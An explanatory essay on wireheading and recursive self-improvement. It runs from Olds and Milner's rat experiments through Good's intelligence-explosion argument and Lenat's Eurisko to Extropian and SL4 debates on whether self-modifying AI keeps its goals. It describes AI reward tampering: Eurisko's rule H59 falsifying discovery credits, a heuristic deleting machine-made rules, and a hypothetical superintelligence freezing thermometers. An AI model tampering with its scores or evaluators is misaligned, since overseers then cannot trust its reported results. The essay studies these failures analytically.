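# Wireheading and runaway self-improvement as two possible outcomes of self-modifying AI

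## What wireheading and recursive self-improvement are

A self-modifying AI is a program that can change its own code, rules, goals or weights (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns). Suppose one such program translates contracts, and a separate piece of code scores each translation from 0 to 100. The program can raise its average score by finding and rewriting the parts of itself that cause errors, which makes it a better translator. It can also raise the average by rewriting the scoring code to return 100 for everything.

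An agent wireheads when it raises its measured reward by tampering with the measurement instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each gain in ability makes the next gain easier to find. An intelligence explosion is the same process running fast enough to far surpass human ability. Both wireheading and recursive self-improvement require a machine that can modify itself, and which is more likely remains in dispute.

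### Rats, wires and the word

Roman Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) traces the word "wirehead" to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner ran on rats at McGill University in the 1950s. In a 1956 article, excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, Olds recalled that he had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to give brief shocks to a rat with an electrode in its brain when he noticed, by accident, that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one.

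Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, tested the effect with a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes a three-hour "acquisition" period, when each press sent current into the rat's brain, and a 30-minute "extinction" period, when the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner measured the share of half-minute intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. A higher share with the current on meant the electrode was in a rewarding spot, and a lower share meant it was in a punishing one. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed in 75 to 92 percent of intervals with the current on and 6 to 21 percent with it off, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes. Olds and Milner called this reward's control over the animals "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any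 other reward" in earlier animal research.

Four years later, Olds (1958) gave fuller numbers in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A rat whose pedal delivered no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the box's only opening. After that, the rate fell to five times an hour or less. When the pedal sent current to a rewarding area of the brain, the rate rose to 200 or more an hour, and to 7,000 in one region. In a test of how much pain rats would endure, a rat got three brain stimulations at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. The current in the grid kept rising. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation endured far more pain than rats crossing for food after a day without it.

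Olds's rats differed in how persistently they pressed a lever for brain stimulation. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with septal electrodes, the site of the famous 1954 result, seemed to get enough. An animal that pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. Retellings often end with the rat pressing until it dies, including Yampolskiy's, in which the animal loses all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and dies early. In every case people implanted the electrode, whereas a machine with access to its own code could make the equivalent change to itself.

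Larry Niven's Known Space stories include human counterparts to the rat, called wireheads. According to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, they carry an implant called a droud that stimulates the pleasure centres of the brain, and most of them die because they neglect everything else. "Death by Ecstasy", first published in 1969 under another title, centres on one such death. The extract on AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page opens in 2123, when the manager of an apartment building uses a passkey to check on a tenant whom nobody has seen for weeks.

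Transhumanists, who want to use technology to redesign human beings, have argued at length about whether the wire would be bad for people, which is less obvious than Niven makes it look. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, David Pearce acknowledges the wire's main attraction, which is that people tire of food, drink and sex but stimulation of the pleasure centres "never palls". (Olds's septal rats are hard to reconcile with that claim.) Pearce still rejects wireheading as a programme, calling electrodes and drugs "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". Pearce would instead use genetic engineering to raise the level around which people's moods vary, so that they would still feel better at some times than others, and keep their curiosity and their affection for one another, but never suffer. Pearce also mentions that some investigators think the dopamine pathway carries wanting more than pleasure, in which case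 a rat's furious lever-pressing is poor evidence that it is happy.

Others defend wireheading outright. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous writer who thinks that wireheads might be more active and productive than their ancestors, because pleasure and motivation are closely linked. A second anonymous writer pictures a civilization "blissing out" while robots feed it, with no art, love or scientific discovery. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that offers a simulated life more agreeable than the real one, is a classic attempt to show that people value more than how they feel. Another objection is that wireheads consume without producing, though Yampolskiy points out that this objection would be much weaker if machines could supply nearly unlimited wealth.

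Most of this dispute does not apply to machines, since Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense. But the mechanism does apply, because a machine can also skip the work and directly increase the quantity that the work would normally increase.

### Scores, judges and goals

For a learning system, that quantity is the reward signal, the number the system receives as a measure of how well it is doing. The mark on a pupil's essay is an everyday example. The reward channel is everything that produces and carries the signal. For the essay mark, it includes the teacher who reads the essay and the computer that stores the grade. For a machine, it includes sensors, code and memory, along with any people who judge the output.

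An evaluator is whatever decides if a change to a system counts as an improvement. When a cook halves the sugar in a cake, the family is the evaluator, because their verdict decides whether the cook keeps the new recipe. A program that rewrites itself needs an evaluator to tell better versions from worse ones. If the program can also edit its evaluator, the evaluator is as open to tampering as any other score.

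An agent's goal system is the part that represents its goals and uses them to choose actions. In a car's navigation unit, it is the stored destination together with the routine that picks each turn. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Someone looking for a flat might give 9 to a quiet one by the park and 3 to one above a nightclub. Yampolskiy treats "reward function" and "utility function" as synonyms, but the flat example shows why it can help to distinguish them. Changing the nightclub flat's score to 9 would not make it quieter, so the change would satisfy someone who wanted only high scores but would not help someone who wanted to sleep.

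Reward hacking is a wider class than wireheading. It covers every way to score well without doing the intended task, including exploiting a badly written test that nobody has tampered with. Two of Yampolskiy's examples of academic cheating show the difference. A student who breaks into the school's computer and changes a grade is wireheading, because the student has interfered with the measurement. A student who copies a friend's homework is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the teacher and the computer still work normally and have only received misleading input. Yampolskiy, whose looser definition also includes counterfeit money and birth control, counts both as wireheading. Bribery, another of his examples, is wireheading under the narrower definition too, because the teacher is part of the reward channel.

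The same distinction applies to software. Suppose a program must write a function that sorts lists, and a test file checks the function on three lists. If the program writes a function that just returns stored answers for those three lists, it has exploited a weak test, but if it edits the test file to always report a pass, it has wireheaded. Yampolskiy found very few real cases in machines at the time, and both of his historical examples came from Eurisko, a program in which one rule credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

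### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The standard argument for runaway improvement comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good had a version of the argument by 1959 (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The passage later writers quote is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good expected such a machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how it might behave. Olds began the rat experiments under Hebb's guidance.

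With one link that Good left implicit (the fourth), the argument runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and so, if people designed it, a better machine than itself.
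4. That better machine could do the same, and so could its successor.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition.

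Good has to assume that every machine in the chain is motivated to build a better successor, because steps 3 and 4 are about what machines could do and step 5 is about what would happen. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers makes this assumption explicit, saying that the sequence follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that keeps a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motivational. A machine smarter than any human might be disinclined to build its successor because its designers made it so, or because it could see that a successor was not in its interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. Wireheading could be one of them, if a machine that already has a perfect score loses its reason to build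 a smarter machine.

Chalmers also offers a reply for those who believe in an intelligence explosion. A single machine that greatly valued creating more capable machines might be enough to start the explosion, provided that it came first. If it came later, other equally capable machines might hold it back.

Apart from motivation, the argument for runaway self-improvement depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but doubts that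 they will set in so early, because small differences in ability between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. In the pile that went critical in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky calls this ratio k and asks what k would be for a machine that reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. If k is below one, the gains shrink and the process dies out. If k is slightly above one, machines speed up economic growth gradually, and people have some chance to react. An explosion needs a k well above one and returns that arrive quickly, for instance from better software rather than new chip factories. Yudkowsky leaves the value of k as an open problem, but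 even a very large k would produce no gains if the machine never invested its intelligence in improving itself.

### The Extropians and SL4

Good's article made little impression on academics at the time, and Chalmers notes that the discussion moved largely to Internet forums and other places outside universities. (Thorstad names Ray Solomonoff, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among the argument's later defenders.) Two mailing lists matter most here. The Extropians list belonged to the circle around the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization. In *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, Max More (2001), writing as the institute's president, said that a poster named Perry had started the list, and pointed to 1991 in the institute's history. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces a roll of notable members, including Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the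 AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Wei Dai and Hal Finney. Yudkowsky was on the list by November 1996, when *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996) described its members to an outsider as "transhuman technology advocates". In September 1998 Hanson led a debate there on the "singularity", the upheaval that superhuman intelligence might bring, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the word, sent in replies. The institute's board decided to close the organization in 2006, according to doc.surf.

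SL4 was a narrower list. The name stands for "shock level 4", from a scale Yudkowsky devised. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* says the scale shows how much future technology a person can face with "calm acceptance". Yudkowsky was a central figure on the list. In February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) announced its first live chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, on a server borrowed from the Extropy Institute. The message described SL4 as a "topic focus" list whose moderators preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. One of those topics was seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI built to understand and improve its own design. Members were already discussing how to create one in April 2001, when Arctic Fox (2001) directed readers to the list's archive in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*. By 2011 the list was nearly inactive.

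## Eurisko, the program that credited itself with other rules' discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was building Eurisko about twenty years before SL4's members discussed seed AI. The program could rewrite its own rules. Yampolskiy took his two historical examples from it, and Yudkowsky discussed it in 2001 when arguing that wireheading is avoidable.

Lenat started on Eurisko in 1976 because his previous program, AM (Automated Mathematician), had stalled. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which took AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led from divisors to numbers with only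 two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began producing junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for arithmetic. He added some new ones by hand, which helped slightly, and then set out to build a program that would write its own heuristics.

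### Rules as editable records

Eurisko stored everything it worked with as records with labelled fields called slots. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, prints the record for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its Worth slot holds 100, down from an initial 500, because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make energy guns useless. A second slot, MyWorth, holds 400 and rates how useful the record itself has been to the program. Both scales run from 0 to 1000. The MyCreator slot holds "DLenat" because Lenat typed the record in. When one of Eurisko's rules created a record, this slot held that rule's name.

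Eurisko stored its rules, or heuristics, as records in the same format as its weapons, so a rule that could alter a weapon's record could also alter a rule's. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) describes a heuristic as a bundle of attributes, including the conditions under which it applies, the actions it takes, its worth, its origin and its average running time. By 1982 Lenat had written 25 heuristics about heuristics by hand, and Eurisko had produced more than 300 others.

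The program ran in three nested loops. It picked a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the rules to apply to the task. Each loop ended with a "post-mortem", which recorded such things as the time and memory used and any new records. One of the cycles that Lenat describes began with a heuristic called H12, which had a long run of successes:

1. Another rule held that an operation with many successes is worth generalizing. It led to a new task on the agenda, to make more general versions of H12.
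2. When the task came up, Eurisko gathered the rules that might help. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task, and the test joined its conditions with AND. One of the helping rules replaced the AND with OR.
3. The altered version passed the quick test much more often. It was never truly relevant any more often, and the test was no faster, so the change had gained nothing.
4. Eurisko deleted the altered version and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented it. One banned replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, another banned generalizing the quick test at all, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot.
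5. Most of these bans were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and kept a record of the results. The first ban became permanent, as did a variant of the second.

The cycle therefore gave Eurisko two new rules for writing rules, a very small-scale example of the self-improvement Good had in mind.

### Two tournaments and a morning cull

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game with a tournament in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to choose, so nobody could try every combination. Lenat entered 146 records describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, at first at random, and simulated a battle between the old and new versions. It then turned the differences between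 winner and loser into design rules, which guided the next alterations. According to Johnson, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most other players brought about 20 agile ships with one enormous gun each. In the first battle of the 1981 tournament, the opponent sank 50 of Eurisko's ships in four rounds but lost 19 of its own 20. Most later opponents gave up within minutes. The organizers then changed the rules and did not release the final version until about a week before the 1982 event. Eurisko won again, this time with fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

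Lenat acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the game's rules and little that would apply to real navies. Under those rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people aboard, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. For a navy that wanted real warships, this would be reward hacking, though not wireheading, but the loopholes suited Lenat because he wanted to win the tournament.

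Eurisko ran overnight, and each morning Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. Eurisko's rules could not modify this part of the evaluation. Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he caught errors that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time". The split is only Lenat's impression, since he reports no run without his morning review for comparison. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of today's self-improving agents, cites a 1987 judgement by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that programs like Eurisko depended heavily on their user as an outside evaluator.

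The program had some success at improving its own code. Lenat gave it records for 200 common functions of Lisp, the language he had written it in. Two of these functions, EQ and EQUAL, test whether two things are the same. EQ is faster but stricter, and can return "no" where EQUAL returns "yes". Eurisko conjectured, correctly, that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, and began substituting one for the other in its own code. Most of the substitutions were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. Lenat had also wanted the program to rewrite the code controlling its three loops, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs".

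### How H59 reached a Worth of 999

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but at first could not see why it was so valuable. After watching it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson describes the same behavior in terms of slots. The rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots, but did nothing else useful.

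Lenat does not give the formula for how a rule earned Worth from its discoveries, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ten ordinary rules and H59 all start with a Worth of 500. Each night every ordinary rule makes five conjectures, one valuable and four worthless. A rule gains 10 points for each valuable conjecture that bears its name and loses 2 for each worthless one, so an ordinary rule gains a net 2 points a night. H59 makes no conjectures. After Eurisko has scored the other rules' conjectures, H59 adds its name to the ten valuable ones and gains 100 points. After five nights the ordinary rules are at 510 and H59 is at 1000, the top of the scale.

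H59 does so well partly because it gets points for ten rules' successes, while an honest rule gets points only for its own. It also adds its name to a conjecture only after the conjecture has been scored, so its name never appears on a failure. Raising the penalty for a worthless conjecture from 2 points to 3 would make matters worse, because the honest rules would then lose 2 points a night while H59 still gained 100. A high Worth mattered because Eurisko preferred rules with higher Worth when other considerations were equal.

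This was wireheading in the narrow sense, although H59 tampered with only one part of the reward channel. The conjectures were genuine, and H59 did not change their scores. It falsified the record of which rule had made each one, and Eurisko used that record to decide which rules were worth keeping.

Johnson wrote that H59 "had learned how to cheat", but that overstates what H59 could do. Eurisko had tasks and reasons for doing them, but no goal system that represented what the Worth scores were for, and H59 was a few lines of code that represented only the slots it read and wrote. Eurisko generated many altered rules, one of them happened to put its name on other rules' discoveries, and the scoring scheme rewarded it. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might come to invent their own standards of judgement, describes rules like this as parasitic because they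 captured the criterion that scored them. The comparison also fits because Eurisko as a whole gained nothing when H59's score went up. A machine that sets its own total score to the maximum is a different case, and H59 is weak evidence about how often that would happen. It is better evidence that a system can come to falsify its scores without any part of it wanting a high score, since Eurisko needed only a process that kept whatever scored well and scores that the rules themselves could edit.

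H59 seems to have come before the tournaments. Lenat calls it one of the first rules Eurisko made, and the three heuristics he later wrote for simulating Traveller battles are numbered H61 to H63. If H59 did come first, Eurisko had its greatest successes after producing a wireheading rule, but only once Lenat had noticed the rule and dealt with it.

### The protected layer and the rule that deleted itself

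Lenat found this kind of tampering "particularly difficult to prevent". Any safeguard, such as a check that the rule named as discoverer had run when the conjecture appeared, would be code inside Eurisko, to which the rules had full access. A rule that removed or weakened the check would benefit, as H59 had by adding its name to conjectures, so the scoring scheme would favour it too. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

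Lenat describes this remedy in one sentence, without listing what the layer contained or reporting whether any later rule bypassed it. Locking the scoring formula would not have been enough to stop a rule like H59, because H59 never changed the formula. The layer would also have had to control which rules could write in the MyCreator slot. No lock of this kind can stop a rule from getting a high Worth by producing useless conjectures that score well, so Lenat's morning reading still mattered.

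Lenat had stored the control code as ordinary records so that Eurisko could improve it, but moving code into the protected layer blocked good changes to it as well as bad ones. He probably lost little, because the program's attempts to change its control code had gone badly. It would be harder to choose what to lock in a program that was better at rewriting itself.

Lenat thought a second fault was even stranger. While running what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made and was among the first that Eurisko deleted, so the problem went away. Lenat rightly attributed this to luck, because if Eurisko had deleted that heuristic last, it would already have destroyed every other heuristic it had written.

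This second rule did not wirehead, since it did not raise any score. Like H59, though, it shows how vulnerable a program is when its standards of judgement are ordinary records that its own rules can rewrite. Johnson mentions a third, related fault, in which a mutant heuristic did little except trigger itself repeatedly, trapping the program in an endless loop.

### Why the gains levelled off

Eurisko did not take off even after Lenat had protected the scoring from H59, for reasons that have little to do with wireheading. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) acknowledged that getting a program to learn new heuristics had proved much harder than it first seemed. They attributed much of the difficulty to representation, the form in which a program stores its knowledge.

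AM defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of Lisp and made new concepts by altering the code. In Lenat's example, the program starts with the definition of a set whose members are all sets and replaces "set" with "list". The result is a list whose members are all lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes often produced meaningful concepts because Lisp suits mathematics so well, and Lenat came to think that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to the longer definitions seldom produced anything useful.

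Many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, so when Lenat first let heuristics operate on one another, the results were terrible "time after time". Over six years he split the long passages of code into many specialized slots, shrinking the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Altered heuristics started to be worth keeping only after that. But Eurisko also needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

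In AM, each discovery made the next one harder because the definitions got longer, which is the reverse of recursive self-improvement. In Eurisko, a person had to keep redesigning the format to prevent this. Every new subject also needed its own hand-written concepts and starting heuristics. According to the LessWrong wiki's article on Eurisko, this need led Lenat to his next project, Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense knowledge. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

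Nobody properly tested Lenat and Brown's explanation at the time. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) had already complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote in a Usenet post from about 1987 that AM was a success as a program but a "methodological failure", because there were no follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped. Eurisko was even harder to study because Lenat did not share its source code, and in later decades he said he had no copy.

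Lenat's code turned up in November 2023, after his death, when a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for some file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found his old Stanford files in SAILDART, an online archive. The files had been password-protected during his lifetime. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user soon had Eurisko running "with almost no changes". That makes it possible in principle to look for H59, or to remove the protected layer and see how often something like it appears. The files may not be the right version, though, because the fleet runs were on Xerox machines and the archive holds Lenat's Stanford account. No one seems to have published such a study yet, so the only evidence for H59 is still Lenat's own account.

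## Creating Friendly AI and the case against inevitable wireheading

Lenat dealt with H59 by moving some of Eurisko's code out of reach of its rules. On the Extropians list in the late 1990s, people argued about whether a lock like that, or any goal at all, would last inside a machine much cleverer than its designers. The programmer Lee Daniel Crocker (1996), in *Goal-based AI*, favoured locks. He did not mind what an AI concluded, even that it should kill him, as long as its hardware could not act on the conclusion until the AI had persuaded him to trust it. An opponent had objected that evolution never fixed human goals so firmly, since people can choose celibacy. Crocker replied that evolution is stupid and human designers could do better. Yudkowsky wanted no locks, advising in the same thread to "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose".

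A month later, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997) brought wireheading into the argument. Bostrom called a system "autopotent" if it had complete power over itself and a good understanding of how it works. If people ask such a system to solve a hard physics problem and reward it with pleasure for succeeding, and pleasure is its ultimate goal, it will see that it can turn the pleasure on directly. It could even rewire itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem. Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent agent could live for its own pleasure. He thus predicted wireheading without qualification, but only for autopotent systems whose ultimate goal is pleasure, and he did not compare its likelihood with that of runaway self-improvement.

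Bostrom's remedy was to give the system a goal outside itself. If it ultimately wants the physics problem solved, it has no reason to make itself feel pleasure or falsely believe it has the answer, because neither would solve the problem. Hanson (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, suggested instead that the system could want to do what people ask and also want to keep wanting it, an idea he credited to Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Bostrom agreed the next day, and added that a goal can specify how a state comes about as well as the state itself. For example, a machine that wants only to believe a theorem can edit its beliefs, but it has to check the theorem if its goal is to believe it as a result of checking.

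### Whether a mind keeps its goals

In February 1999 Bostrom told the list that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, by definition. "You are *wrong*," Yudkowsky answered. He thought that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out goals of its own, whatever goals it started with, and that he had a formal result to prove it. (Bostrom's first response was "What?!?")

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning the next day. Start an AI with no goals, only the thought that something might be worth pursuing. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has real value, and 1 − *p* the probability that none does. If nothing has value, every choice is as good as every other, so that possibility adds zero to any comparison. The expected advantage of choice A over choice B is

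*p* × (value of A − value of B) + (1 − *p*) × 0

As long as *p* is above zero, its exact size doesn't affect which choice is better. The AI can act as if something matters without being sure that anything does. Yudkowsky expected goals derived this way to conflict with any that programmers had installed.

The formula shows only that an uncertain AI has a reason to choose, but it doesn't determine which choice is better. Yudkowsky supplied his own judgements about that, for example that joy is more likely than pain to be good. An AI without such judgements could not use the formula to decide what to do.

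Bostrom made a similar argument to another member, Billy Brown, who expected an AI to revise its values as it grew. In Brown's example, an AI starts from "harming humans is wrong", extends the rule to all living things, and ends up willing to blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom asked what criteria a superintelligence would use to decide that its fundamental values needed changing. He argued that people who deliberately revise a value do so by appeal to a deeper one. He accepted that fundamental values can change, but not that anyone changes them by rational choice.

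Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample. He wrote that he had at first valued only food, sleep and survival, then wanted to serve humanity, and then to cause a Singularity. His fundamental value was now "do what is right". Bostrom replied that values can shift without a rational choice, as they do at puberty, and that people are often not driven by the values they profess. He also thought "do what is right" was close to empty as a value.

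Yudkowsky had a better argument in *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which imagines two AIs that differ only in how they store their goals. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal "maximize joy" and no recorded reason for it. Yudkowsky's AI starts with no goal, but derives one from beliefs spread through its knowledge. When each AI redesigns its own goal system, Bostrom's may take the unexplained goal for a leftover of the old design and drop it, while Yudkowsky's can derive its goal again from those beliefs. Yudkowsky admitted that a competent designer would have made either AI ask for advice first, but Bostrom's definition doesn't protect against this kind of accident, because a mind that does not want to change its values can still lose them through a clumsy rewrite.

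Yudkowsky's own position kept changing. In that same post, he wrote that he had realized "this very day" that an AI needs no goal system, and that he had been "flat wrong" to expect a superintelligence to keep one. In August 1999, he estimated a 50 percent chance that superintelligences would be benevolent and wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. By September 2000, he believed, as he had not two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there turned out to be no objective meaning of life. In 2004, he wrote that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

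### The view that any indicator of success becomes the goal

The web page about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky promised in his September 2000 message grew into a book. Friendly AI is his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. The draft he announced to the Extropians in April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it was meant to supplement. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit where he worked, published the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), that June. It has two short sections on wireheading.

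In the book, a supergoal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is only a means to something else. Yudkowsky had often heard that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure because nothing else is rational. The first wireheading section addresses a stronger claim, that pleasure and pain are part of any goal system by definition. On this view, the code that registers success will come to matter more to the system than success itself. Every indicator of success is then the real supergoal, and a machine that can change its own indicator will set it to the maximum.

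Yudkowsky does not name anyone who held this view. The closest named example is den Otter, a list member who argued in 1999 that seeking the highest possible pleasure makes the most sense "by definition". But den Otter was explaining what he wanted for himself as an uploaded mind, not predicting that machines would wirehead instead of improving themselves. He also planned to keep increasing his own knowledge and power.

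Yudkowsky calls the view that wireheading is inevitable a fallacy, but there is a reasonable case for it. A program has contact with the world only through its sensors and memory, so its signal of success must be some physical state that it could in principle change. If its code picks actions by comparing the values of that state, someone who read the code without knowing the designers' intentions would say that the program seeks high values. H59 behaved as this view predicts, although nobody had written it to cheat.

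### Beliefs instead of counters

Yudkowsky's first reply is that an AI can notice success through a thought, without a separate mechanism like pleasure in humans. Suppose an AI crossing a room trips on a banana peel because something distracted it. It can reason that the distraction delayed it, that this could happen again, and that it should give more weight to the routines that were suggesting it look at the floor. Pain and pleasure make such adjustments automatically in animals, which evolved them long before they could reason. An AI that can reason could make them deliberately, as a subgoal of getting across rooms.

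This reply answers the claim about definitions well, since it describes a goal system with no pleasure in it, but it protects less well against wireheading. A machine that can edit its own memory can write the thought "I have crossed the room" there without moving. Bostrom's physics machine could likewise give itself a false belief. The reply also assumes an AI that can already reason about its mistakes. A simpler learner needs an automatic score because it has nothing else to learn from.

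The second reply is that this reasoning leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a mind has a counter that records how many goals it has achieved, and it decides that its real purpose is to make the number as large as possible, even if it has to convert whole solar systems into storage for the digits. Yudkowsky asks why the mind would not, by the same logic, confuse the counter with its beliefs about the counter and decide that its real purpose is to think that the number is large. He had used the same argument with den Otter in 1999, saying that if happiness is the goal, and you know you are happy by thinking you are, then perhaps you should spend your life trying to think you are happy.

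If a machine always replaced its goal with an indicator of that goal, it would then have to replace that indicator with another, without end, so wireheading cannot be a universal law. But the replacement can stop at some point in a particular machine. If its code chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the highest number at one memory address, the replacement stops at that address, because the machine uses its beliefs about the number only to predict it. The regress is therefore no reason to think that a machine with that code is any less vulnerable to wireheading.

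### Judging a future by present goals

Yudkowsky's third reply, which he called the most subtle, is the one later writers took up. An AI deciding whether to change itself judges each possible future by how well it would meet the AI's current goals, not by how satisfied its future self would be. When it pictures a future in which its goal system has broken down and is registering enormous pleasure, its reaction is "not 'Oh boy!', but 'Uh oh'".

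Bostrom's physics machine can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Its memory holds a count of the problems it has solved. A year of work would solve three problems and raise the count by three. Overwriting the count would solve none and raise it by a billion. If the machine ranks futures by problems solved, it will choose to work, and if it ranks them by the count, it will choose to overwrite the count. The choice depends on which quantity it compares, because it predicts the same two futures either way, and greater intelligence would only make those predictions more accurate.

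The same reasoning applies to a machine that could rewrite its goals instead of its count. It would be perfectly content afterwards, but it has to decide using the goals it has now. In September 1999, Yudkowsky had asked den Otter to imagine that someone performed "dark neurosurgeries" on him that left him blissfully satisfied with a life of servitude. Yudkowsky argued that den Otter would not want this more than an ice cream, however great the satisfaction, because he would regard that satisfaction as invalid.

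Bostrom had made the central point four years earlier, and Yudkowsky had spent February 1999 attacking a similar one. He did not simply adopt Bostrom's position, though. In a footnote, the book describes an AI that is uncertain about its supergoals and can accept that a future version of itself might have better ones. Whether it accepts a change depends on the cause. Learning that it had misunderstood its programmers would presumably be a valid cause. Wireheading is an "extraneous" one, because the new goal would come from a quirk of how the machine stores its goals. This leaves room for moral growth, but the AI now needs a reliable test for valid causes, which again raises Bostrom's question to Brown about what standard it would use.

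In the undated essay *The Wirehead Problem*, Tim Tyler credits Yudkowsky with pioneering this solution and distinguishes two conditions it depends on. The machine must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent the state of the world that people want. Tyler expects most of the trouble to come from the second condition. If people want a cooler planet and tell a superintelligence to minimize the readings on a set of thermometers, it may put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Judging by its current goals would not stop it, because low readings are its current goal.

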